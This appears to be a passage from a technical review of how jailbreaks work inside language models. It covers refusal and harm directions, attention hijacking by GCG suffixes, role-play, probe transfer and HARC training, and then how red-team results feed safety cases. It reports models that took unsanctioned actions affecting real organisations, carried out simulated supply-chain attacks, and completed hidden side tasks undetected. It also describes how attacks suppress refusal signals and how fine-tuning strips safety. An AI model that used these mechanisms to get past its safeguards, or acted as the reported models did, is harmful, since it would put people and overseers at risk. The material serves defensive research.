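Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Removing r made all of them answer harmful requests and barely changed their scores on most tests of general ability. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

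The refusal direction doesn't explain everything that keeps a model safe. With it removed, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests, but to only 22.6% when the prompt included the model's standard safety instructions. Arditi and colleagues warn that the name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, and that the direction might represent something like danger rather than refusal.

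A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether a jailbreak will succeed. A probe shows only that the activations contain this information, but researchers can use steering to show that a direction affects behaviour.

### What a GCG suffix changes

Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful requests through Qwen 1.8B with no suffix, with a working adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal signal was strong with no suffix and with the random suffix, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of a harmless request.

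Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The heads that contributed most to this signal normally drew on the harmful request, but with the adversarial suffix they drew mainly on the suffix. This plausibly explains how the attack works, but the evidence comes from one suffix on one small model.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* tested the same idea on a much larger scale, with 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, the researchers stopped the final template tokens from receiving any information from the suffix. Almost every jailbreak then failed, even when they forced the reply to begin with an agreeable word. They also paired successful and failed prompts that made the same request, and copied the attention outputs at those template tokens from the successful prompt to the failed one. Most of the failed attacks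 then succeeded.

These results help explain why GCG still sometimes worked after Qi and colleagues' recovery training. The suffix also changes what information reaches the point where the reply begins.

GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much to the attention output at the last template token as other added text did, including a hand-written jailbreak that demands an agreeable opening. The harmful request's contribution almost disappeared. Hand-written jailbreaks can therefore succeed without dominating the model's attention to this degree.

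A suffix's influence on attention correlated moderately with its universality (rank correlation 0.55), which leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained. The correlation held even when the researchers measured influence only on requests the model had refused, so it wasn't just a by-product of the attacks succeeding.

Weakening the strongest 1% of these attention links cut the success rate of a set of GCG prompts from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama-3.1. Scores on general tests fell by at most about two points. The suffixes were fixed, however, and a new search might find some that work despite the defence.

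### What role-play changes

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, did a similar study of readable prompts on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote four role-play templates, including a military intelligence task and a red-team exercise. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one on the same topic in the same form. On average, the templates reduced refusal rates from between 41% and 99% to 10% or less.

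The researchers measured the difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests, first without role-play (r) and then with it (δ). They compared the two with a score:

score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means that the original difference between harmful and harmless requests keeps its full strength under role-play, and 0 means that it has disappeared. For requests that the models stopped refusing, the later layers kept most of the difference at the request itself, with scores between 0.75 and 0.80, but little of it at the template tokens just before the reply, where scores were 0.09 to 0.14.

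The score at the template tokens was also low, at 0.26 to 0.30, for requests that the models still refused. Role-play had weakened the signal in these requests too, so the difference between refusal and compliance may be a fairly small further drop in the signal.

One flaw in the comparison is that the plain prompts included a standard system message and the role-play prompts didn't. Gemma had no system message in either case, and its scores were similar (0.80 at the request and 0.11 before the reply), so the missing message probably isn't the cause.

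Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the weakened signal mattered by adding the missing difference back at the template tokens. With the best settings, the models refused every request that role-play had got them to answer. This result may be too favourable, because the researchers used the same requests to calculate the correction and to test it.

A test on new requests gives better evidence. The researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with the outputs from a prompt without the fictional scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 49.6 to 62.6). The reverse swap raised it by only 20.5 points, so these heads account for an important part of the effect but not all of it.

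The effect of each part of a role-play prompt also depended on the other parts. Adding a scenario to a prompt that already had task rules and output instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding those rules and instructions to a scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding a persona to a prompt that had all three raised it by only 12.4 points, perhaps because compliance was already high.

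Role-play and GCG suffixes both interfere with information about the request at the last few tokens before the reply. GCG nearly eliminates the request's contribution there. With role-play, the harm signal is clear at the request's tokens but faint by the time the model starts to answer. A defence that preserves this information could help against both kinds of attack.

### Recognizing harm and refusing are separate

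*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the signals for harm and refusal appear at different tokens. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused. At the last template token, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. A harmful request that the model accepted therefore fell in the harmful cluster at the first position and in the accepted cluster at the second.

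Zhao and colleagues calculated a harm direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Llama-2 it was only about 0.1, according to their talk. Adding either direction could make the model refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone couldn't show what each direction represents.

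The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, it answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the harm direction affects the model's judgement of whether a request is harmful, while the refusal direction mostly makes the model produce words of refusal.

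Zhao and colleagues then compared successful jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. The refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal was still strong for some kinds of jailbreak. A detector based on Qwen2's harm signal flagged 75% of the successful persuasion prompts as harmful, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 17.8%. In most of these cases, persuasion got the model to comply without removing its internal signal of harm.

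This separates two failures of depth:

- If the harm signal is missing, the model has failed at harm recognition. Its developer needs to teach it that harmful requests can come in unfamiliar forms.
- If the harm signal is present but the model complies, recognition has worked and failed to control the answer. More examples of harmful requests may not help, because the model can already identify them.

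The second failure is stronger evidence against stable values, but it has two possible explanations. The harm signal may reach the start of the reply but be outweighed by another goal, such as following instructions, or it may never reach that point. The role-play results fit the second explanation better, which looks more like a faulty connection than a decision that the harm is acceptable.

A developer could more easily use the harm signal to stop a reply from outside than to make the model itself refuse selectively. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied prefilling attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A monitor that read the signal identified every attacked harmful prompt with no false alarms. But strengthening the signal during the reply restored refusal on only 71% to 83% of harmful prompts, even at the best settings, and also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless ones.

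### Whether all jailbreaks use the same mechanism

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) concluded in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that different jailbreaks share a mechanism. They used 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they calculated a "jailbreak vector", the average change in activations when they added the jailbreak to a plain request. The vectors' average cosine similarity was between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four models they studied most closely.

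Squaring the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, which is about 24% to 44% for these averages. The jailbreak vectors therefore had a substantial part in common, but more than half of a typical vector's squared length lay in other directions.

Ball and colleagues then subtracted each vector from the activations during jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, including jailbreaks of other types. Every attack had an ASR of 100% before this change. These are the averages afterwards:

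| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without their harm component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |

The vector from GCG stopped every jailbreak tested on the first three models, even though most of the others were readable. Vectors from readable jailbreaks also stopped GCG. Removing the component that lowers the harm signal made these vectors much less effective on those three models, so this component is probably a large part of what the jailbreaks share. MPT is an exception, and other components must matter more there.

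However, subtracting a jailbreak vector may just make the model more likely to refuse any request. The vectors mostly pointed away from the harm direction, so subtracting one strengthens the harm signal, which Zhao and colleagues found can also make the model refuse harmless requests. This could block two jailbreaks even if they work differently. Subtracting the vectors blocked jailbreaks best in Qwen, but it also lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by 16 points. Vicuna and MPT lost at most 2.8 points, so general damage is unlikely to explain the whole result. Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests also caused jailbreaks much more often than adding a random vector did.

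Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion from 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 attacks. They trained probes to predict from a prompt's last token whether a jailbreak would succeed. On new prompts from attacks in the training data, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on all five models and over 80% on three. The researchers then tested probes on each of ten attacks after leaving that attack out of the training data, a test where guessing would be right about half the time.

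| Model | Linear probe | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 47% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | 79% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 51% |

These averages appear to include one test with no attack left out, so accuracy on unfamiliar attacks is probably slightly lower. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different attacks rely on different features of the prompt, though they allow that there may be universal features their probes couldn't detect.

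### Why both results can be right

The difference between linear and non-linear methods doesn't explain the disagreement. A linear probe adds up the activations with fixed weights, while a neural network can also detect interactions between them. Neither worked well on unfamiliar attacks, and their average accuracies across the five models were almost the same (59% and 57%).

The choice of models explains only part of the difference between the two findings. Probes transferred best on Ministral, which had no explicit safety training, and Ball and colleagues worked mostly on models that are easy to jailbreak. But both teams also tested Llama-3.2-3B. On that model, the jailbreak vectors reduced ASR to 14%, compared with 57% for a random vector, while the probes did only a little better than guessing. Both findings can therefore hold for the same model.

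More importantly, the two teams made different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compared jailbreak prompts with plain requests and tested steering only on jailbreaks that had worked. Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. If every jailbreak weakens the harm signal but something else determines whether an attempt succeeds, the first comparison will show a common mechanism and the second may not. Ball and colleagues' data support this explanation, because the jailbreak types that weakened the harm signal most were not the most successful.

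Probes can also fail because their cutoff between success and failure doesn't suit a new attack. Suppose a probe gives successful jailbreaks a score of 2 and failed ones a score of 1, and predicts success above 1.5. If an unfamiliar attack raises all scores by 2, successes score 4 and failures score 3, so the probe predicts success every time. If only 30% of the attempts succeed, its accuracy is 30%, even though its scores still separate successes from failures perfectly. This could explain why some averages are below 50%. Researchers could check by measuring how often a successful jailbreak scores higher than a failed one, which doesn't depend on the cutoff.

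Ball and colleagues may also disagree with Zhao and colleagues partly because the two teams define harm differently. Ball and colleagues measured their harm direction at the end of the instruction, where it may include some of the refusal signal. They confirmed that adding the direction caused refusals, but adding either a harm signal or a refusal signal would do that. When they instead averaged over all the tokens of the prompt, jailbreaks weakened the harm signal less in every model except MPT. Some of the models' apparent failure to recognize harm may therefore have been a failure to refuse.

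The evidence suggests that jailbreaks weaken a shared signal inside the model and also make changes specific to each attack. A defence that restores the shared signal could help against both suffixes and role-play. However, a monitor trained on known jailbreaks needs testing on attacks left out of its training, because high accuracy on familiar attacks is weak evidence that it will detect others.

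### Training the two signals together

If jailbreaks succeed by separating a model's harm signal from its refusal signal, training might reconnect them. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) first measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B during three kinds of readable jailbreak. One of these, CodeAttack, hides a request in a code-completion task.

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the reply |
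|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (role-play) | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| PAIR (revision by a language model) | Reversed | Present | Both strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weaker |

The DAN result agrees with the role-play study. The PAIR result is harder to explain, since a strong refusal signal should have stopped the model from answering. The pattern was different in Qwen2.5-7B, where both signals were moderate to strong under DAN and PAIR. A jailbreak's label therefore doesn't reliably predict which signal it will suppress in another model.

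The missing signal for CodeAttack could mean that the model failed to recognize the harm or that the measurement missed it. The researchers calculated the direction from ordinary harmful requests and ordinary conversations, so it may not detect harm written as code.

HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) trains the model to activate both signals for harmful requests, using this loss:

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

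Here p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions, and m is the target, set at 0.5. If a role-play prompt had a harm score of 0.6 and a refusal score of 0.1, the loss would be 0 + 0.4, so training would strengthen only the refusal signal. The method applies the same rule while the model replies, in case the harm only becomes apparent then. It also trains the model to write refusals and to keep its usual answers to harmless requests.

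Chua and colleagues compared this with ordinary refusal training on the same harmful requests. The first four rows below show Llama-3.1-8B's average harm scores, from 0 to 1, not the share of attacks that worked. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the replies were fully harmful or that all of them were mildly unsuitable.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
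| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 0.655 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.290 |
| Refusal of harmless XSTest prompts | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

HARC nearly eliminated harmful replies to persuasion and nested fiction, but ordinary refusal training did almost as well against persuasion and slightly better against PAIR. HARC's clearer advantage is that it did this without refusing more harmless prompts, partly because of the rule that preserves harmless answers. Training the signals jointly also seems to help, since the average harm score for PAIR, PAP and CodeAttack was 0.120 with the full method and 0.233 with only refusal training and that rule.

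CodeAttack remained the main weakness, even in larger models. Its score fell from 0.688 to 0.242 on Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.632 to 0.438 on Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers explain that HARC strengthens an existing harm signal, so it has little to strengthen when that signal is almost absent. The difference between the two failures of depth matters in practice because HARC can help a model act on harm it recognizes but doesn't reliably teach it to recognize harm in a new form.

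Chua and colleagues didn't test HARC against gradient attacks or attacks adapted to it, so its effect on GCG is unknown. GCG suppresses the refusal signal, which HARC strengthens, but an attacker could search for suffixes that suppress both signals. Someone with the weights can also undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

### Shared directions and transfer between models

These directions may help explain why suffixes optimized on small open models also worked on commercial ones. Models trained on similar text and refusals may represent harm and refusal in similar ways. A suffix that weakens the refusal signal in one model could then weaken it in another.

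Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in every model they tested, and Chua and colleagues found separate harm and refusal directions during the reply in five families of models. The explanation requires similarities like these, but the similarities don't prove it. Both teams had to calculate the directions separately for each model, because the same position in two models' activations doesn't necessarily represent the same thing. Even if two models both have a refusal direction, an attacker could need a different suffix to suppress it in each.

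Chang and colleagues' results suggest that models are only partly similar, since those with the same data but different pretraining runs were often jailbroken by different prompts. A direct test would optimize many suffixes on one model, measure how much each weakens the refusal signal in a second, and check whether those that weaken it most are the ones that transfer. Transfer is easier to explain for persuasive prompts, because both models can interpret the argument even if they represent it differently.

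### How far the results apply to frontier models

The broad findings have held across several families of open models, some with about 70 billion parameters. A frontier model probably also has signals for harm and refusal, and a jailbreak can probably weaken one without the other. The details are less likely to carry over. Llama and Qwen differ in which signals PAIR suppresses and in how separate their harm and refusal directions are, and researchers have studied individual attention heads mainly in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

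Much of this research looks at the last tokens before the reply, where a model that answers immediately must start to refuse or comply. A reasoning model first writes pages of reasoning, and it can detect the harm, or reason its way out of refusing, at many points along the way. Chowdhury and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen3 with reasoning turned off, so those results don't show where the decision occurs when reasoning is on.

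A frontier developer has the weights and can repeat these measurements on its own model. It should calculate the harm direction from closely matched harmful and harmless requests, including requests in code and other unusual forms, and then track both signals through the prompt and the reasoning. It can check that a signal matters by restoring it during jailbreaks left out of the original measurements, and count how many harmless requests the model then refuses. An outside tester who sees only text can't do this, and shouldn't assume that a mechanism found in an 8-billion-parameter model explains a jailbreak of a frontier model.

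## Weighing both kinds of evidence in a safety case

A developer deciding whether to release a model can weigh its jailbreak results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes this definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard and describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous skill. In a control case, the model has the skill, and the developer argues that its safeguards keep people from using it. Jailbreak results are mainly relevant to control cases.

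### The parts of a safety case

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a control case for an imaginary AI assistant. Its main claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a threshold. Three narrower claims support it:

- The assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route to the harm.
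- The risk from that route stays below the threshold while the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its own procedures.
- The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

Most of the testing supports the claim about the route. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route, and a red team tries to get the model to answer them. A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The red team's members must on average be more skilled than a novice, have at least the same resources, and earn large sums for succeeding. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards.

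Account bans would interrupt the testing, so Clymer and colleagues measure them separately. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. Another team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts.

The tests produce a curve, E(r), for the total time a person needs to get r requests past the safeguards. An "uplift model" then turns this time into risk:

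p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre(t) is a novice's chance of causing the harm after time t with an unguarded model, p_post(t) is the same chance with safeguards, and Q is the number of requests the novice makes per day. The calculation is based on the assumption that safeguards only slow people down. Suppose 100 requests at five a day give a 10% chance of success after 20 days. If jailbreaking those requests takes another 40 days, the same 10% chance takes 60 days. If 30 of every 100 would-be attackers persist for 20 days but only 5 persist for 60, the safeguards cut the expected number of successes from 3 to 0.5, ignoring people who give up partway.

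The shape of this curve depends on the type of jailbreak. E(r) keeps rising if an attacker has to build a new conversation for every request, but it barely rises after the first success if the jailbreak is universal, whether that is a GCG suffix or a role-play template. This difference can decide whether the safety case holds, but an average ASR does not show it.

Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team continue after release, and the developer must fix any dangerous weakness within a month. In their simulation, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. These figures were only examples, and a month would be far too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but it is still useful because a developer who uses it must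 state how long the safeguards need to delay an attacker. Reporting an ASR alone doesn't require this.

### Three claims that need different evidence

A safety case for a language model may depend on any of three claims:

- **Misuse:** Outsiders cannot misuse the deployed system.
- **Values:** The model itself holds to its values.
- **Unprompted harm:** The model will not act badly without an attacker.

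A jailbreak counts against the misuse claim if a real attacker could find or copy it and the answer would help them. This applies to unreadable suffixes and clever lies alike, because the claim doesn't depend on why a jailbreak works. A failed attack supports the claim only for attackers with similar skill, access and time.

A safety case's claim about a model's values depends on why the model behaves as it does. A GCG suffix gives the model no argument, so its success is weak evidence about those values. The success of a human-crafted jailbreak can be much stronger evidence, unless it works by deceiving the model about the facts.

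Neither kind of jailbreak tests the claim about unprompted harm, because both need an attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a failure that no jailbreak test would have found. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, although nobody had tried to turn it against its instructions.

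A model can even become more resistant to jailbreaks while its unprompted behaviour gets worse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in September 2026 AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target relies on.) This is only one simulated behaviour, and OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall. Still, the improved jailbreak results would have misled a developer who cited them as evidence about unprompted harm.

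The misuse claim does depend on the other two in one respect, because Clymer and colleagues have to assume that the model behaves in tests as it will after release. They argue that models are unlikely to have goals that would lead them to help novices cause this harm, and that the models of the time couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer needs to recheck that assumption for each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection.

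### Why a blocked answer says nothing good about values

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. An attack that works on Mythos but fails on Fable reveals a difference in the safeguards rather than in the model's values, because the two have the same weights.

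The response to the Fable 5 jailbreak that prompted US export controls is a good example. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This is strong evidence for the misuse claim as far as this technique goes, but it is no evidence that the model has become less willing to help.

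If the model writes a harmful answer with probability q and the classifier blocks a share b of such answers, then:

P(harmful answer reaches the user) = q × (1 − b)

If a model complies with 90% of jailbreak attempts and a classifier blocks 99% of its harmful answers, 0.9% of attempts succeed. The success rate is also 0.9% if the model complies with only 4.5% of attempts and the classifier blocks 80% of the harmful answers. Someone who sees only the overall success rate can't tell these models apart, though one complies twenty times as often.

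The classifier's position also affects what a test shows about the model. If the classifier blocks the prompt before the model reads it, the test provides no evidence about the model. If it blocks the output, the model had probably started to comply, so a correct block is evidence against the values claim. A tester who wants to learn about both claims should log what the model wrote before the classifier acted, or repeat the attack with the classifiers off.

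Disputes about jailbreaks sometimes confuse claims about a model with claims about the whole system, which includes safeguards outside the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have broken Fable 5 with a prompt soon after its launch. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak and pointed to its classifiers and red-teaming. Both sides would be right if the prompt got past the model's own refusals but the classifiers still stopped the dangerous answers.

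### How the setting changes the weights

The same result can be decisive for one product and almost irrelevant for another, because attackers have different access.

| Setting | What attackers can do | Weight of gradient attacks | Weight of human-crafted jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Compute gradients, write the start of a reply, retrain the model, remove classifiers | A success counts fully, but a failure counts for little | A success counts fully, but a failure counts for little |
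| Public chat service | Send messages, read replies, open new accounts | Moderate, mainly through suffixes that transfer | High, if testers attack the whole system |
| Agent reading untrusted text | Hide instructions in web pages, emails or files | Higher than in chat, because nobody may look at the hidden text | High for text that works without a conversation |

An attacker who has a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak. Chua and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo safety training in the models they tested, so resistance to GCG and role-play would add little support for the misuse claim. The developer needs an inability case that still holds after someone retrains the model. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI tested this in open-weight protein models and found that it was effective but might not survive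 fine-tuning.

Most attackers can't run GCG against the model in a public chat service. The best evidence for the misuse claim comes from attacks by skilled people and strong model-driven attacks on the complete system, including its classifiers and account bans. A gradient attack on the model alone matters less, but it could reveal suffixes that someone might find on another model and transfer to this one. It would matter much more if someone stole the weights.

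An agent that reads web pages or email takes in text from people other than its user. A person would find an adversarial suffix suspicious, but may never see one in a hidden part of a page. The attacker usually can't hold a conversation with the agent, so an attack that needs ten turns of gradual persuasion matters less than it would in chat. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the email works on one inbox's agent, it will probably work on most of the others.

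The values claim depends less on the setting, since the weights are the same everywhere, though access affects how well anyone can test it.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. The largest p that would still produce it at least 5% of the time gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

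(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For n = 300, the limit is about 1%. The same calculation applies to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent samples of the situations an agent would meet, up to 2.3% of those situations could still be vulnerable.

A 1% limit on the success rate doesn't rule out a high chance that a second campaign of the same size would find a jailbreak. At that rate, another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

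Attempts by the same person are also not independent, because people reuse their ideas. Let m be the number of attempts per tester and ρ the correlation between one tester's attempts, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they all succeed or fail together. The effective number of attempts is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 10 testers make 30 attempts each and ρ is 0.2, then n_eff = 300/6.8, or about 44. The limit on the success rate rises from 1% to about 7%. More testers with fewer attempts each would have given better evidence for the same total:

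| Testers | Attempts each | Effective attempts | Limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 44 | about 7% |
| 30 | 10 | 107 | about 3% |
| 100 | 3 | 214 | about 1.4% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | about 1% |

By this formula, 10 testers can't provide more than 50 effective attempts, however long they continue. The formula is a rule of thumb, and the answer depends on how skill varies between testers. If their success rates follow a beta distribution, a common way to model such variation, the limit for 10 testers is nearer 3%. Testers also can't estimate the correlation from a campaign with no successes, because all its results are identical. They have to use earlier campaigns in which some attempts worked.

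Anthropic's card shows how strongly real results can cluster. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, Shade, to plant instructions in material that a coding agent would read. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. "Probes" in the table are extra checks for planted instructions. All three models used reasoning.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
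|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

If each attempt against Fable 5.1 with probes had an independent 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would break about 39 of the 40 scenarios. Shade broke only 18, so its successes must have been concentrated in some scenarios. The probes cut successful attempts by 78% but broken scenarios by only 42%. The number of broken scenarios is the more useful figure for a company whose agent faces a persistent attacker.

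Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar pattern when it controlled a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% after eight. A report should therefore give results both per attempt and per scenario, since neither can be calculated from the other.

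### Why the limit fails against attackers who adapt

Even a correct limit on the success rate applies only to attempts like the red team's. An attacker who learns from each failure soon tries attacks that the red team never tried. Once someone finds a reliable jailbreak, people who copy it will succeed almost every time, and the 1% limit will not apply to their attempts.

Changing the attacks can change which model looks safer. On a benchmark of 1,804 fixed attacks, also from Gray Swan, attackers had succeeded after 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. But 9.26% of Shade's attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.68% against Opus 5. The benchmark covered more kinds of task than Shade did, and in about half of its coding runs a classifier passed Fable 5.1's work to an older model. These differences may explain part of the reversal, but a developer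 with only the fixed benchmark would not have known that Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 against Shade.

Shade wasn't fully adaptive either, because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones. An attacker who trained against Fable 5.1 itself would probably do better. But Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the exact scenario and risk detection with every attempt.

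### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

A model may answer billions of queries after release, while a test covers a few thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate failures too rare to appear in the test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it will show the behaviour, rather than recording only whether one response was harmful, because a query that has failed as a jailbreak ten times may still have a one-in-a-million chance of working.

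The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

score of the worst query in n = A + B log n

As a made-up example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the line holds, it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. A test that sampled one response to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

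Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. An underestimate gives a developer false confidence. Across their tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any useful answer.

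The forecasts account for scale, but they assume that queries after release will resemble those in the test, and Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt to the model. Optimization attacks do adapt but, according to the paper, can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss other failures. A developer can therefore use forecasts to assess the risk from ordinary traffic and repeated attempts, and optimization attacks to assess the risk from people who deliberately search for failures.

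The method can also provide evidence about unprompted harm. The researchers generated 100,000 ordinary instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions with options like seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. Choosing an option in a quiz is not the same as taking an action, but this test involves no attacker, unlike a jailbreak test.

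### Combining a gradient result and a human result

A developer may have one result from GCG and another from human testers. The developer can combine them by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but this is correct only if the results are independent under each hypothesis.

Suppose a model is either robust, meaning it refuses because it recognises harm, or fragile, meaning its refusals depend on surface cues. The illustrative numbers below show how many out of 100 models of each kind would withstand each attack.

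| Result | Robust models | Fragile models | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gradient attack fails | 90 | 30 | 3 |
| The human testers fail | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Both fail, if the results are independent | 72 | 6 | 12 |
| Both fail, if they share a cause | 76 | 18 | 4.2 |

If the developer starts at 50% and treats the results as independent, the failure of both attacks raises the probability that the model is robust to 92%. But some fragile models may refuse almost anything on a sensitive subject, which would stop both attacks. In the last row, 18 of the 20 fragile models that withstand people also withstand the gradient attack. The probability of robustness is then 81%, and the chance that the model is fragile rises from 8% to 19%.

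The correct calculation multiplies the ratio for one result by the ratio for the other, given the first:

P(both fail | robust) / P(both fail | fragile) = (80/20) × ((76/80) / (18/20)) = 4 × 1.06

The gradient result would have been worth a factor of 3 alone, but after the human result it adds almost nothing.

Wrongly assuming independence can reverse the conclusion when the results are mixed. Suppose the gradient attack succeeds and the human testers fail. If the results are treated as independent, there are 8 robust models for every 14 fragile ones, so the model is probably fragile. Accounting for the shared cause leaves 4 robust models (80 − 76) and 2 fragile ones (20 − 18), so the model is probably robust. These small numbers depend heavily on guesses, so a developer should check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable guesses.

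The calculation depends on how the two attacks' results correlate among robust models and, separately, among fragile ones. Correlations across different models, such as the one between resistance to PRS and to PAP, are a poor guide to this because they mix the two groups. Developers could estimate the correlation within each group by running both attacks on models deliberately trained to be robust or fragile. They can also measure likely shared causes of the results, for instance by recording how often the model refuses harmless requests, whether a classifier was on, and how many harmful answers the judge missed.

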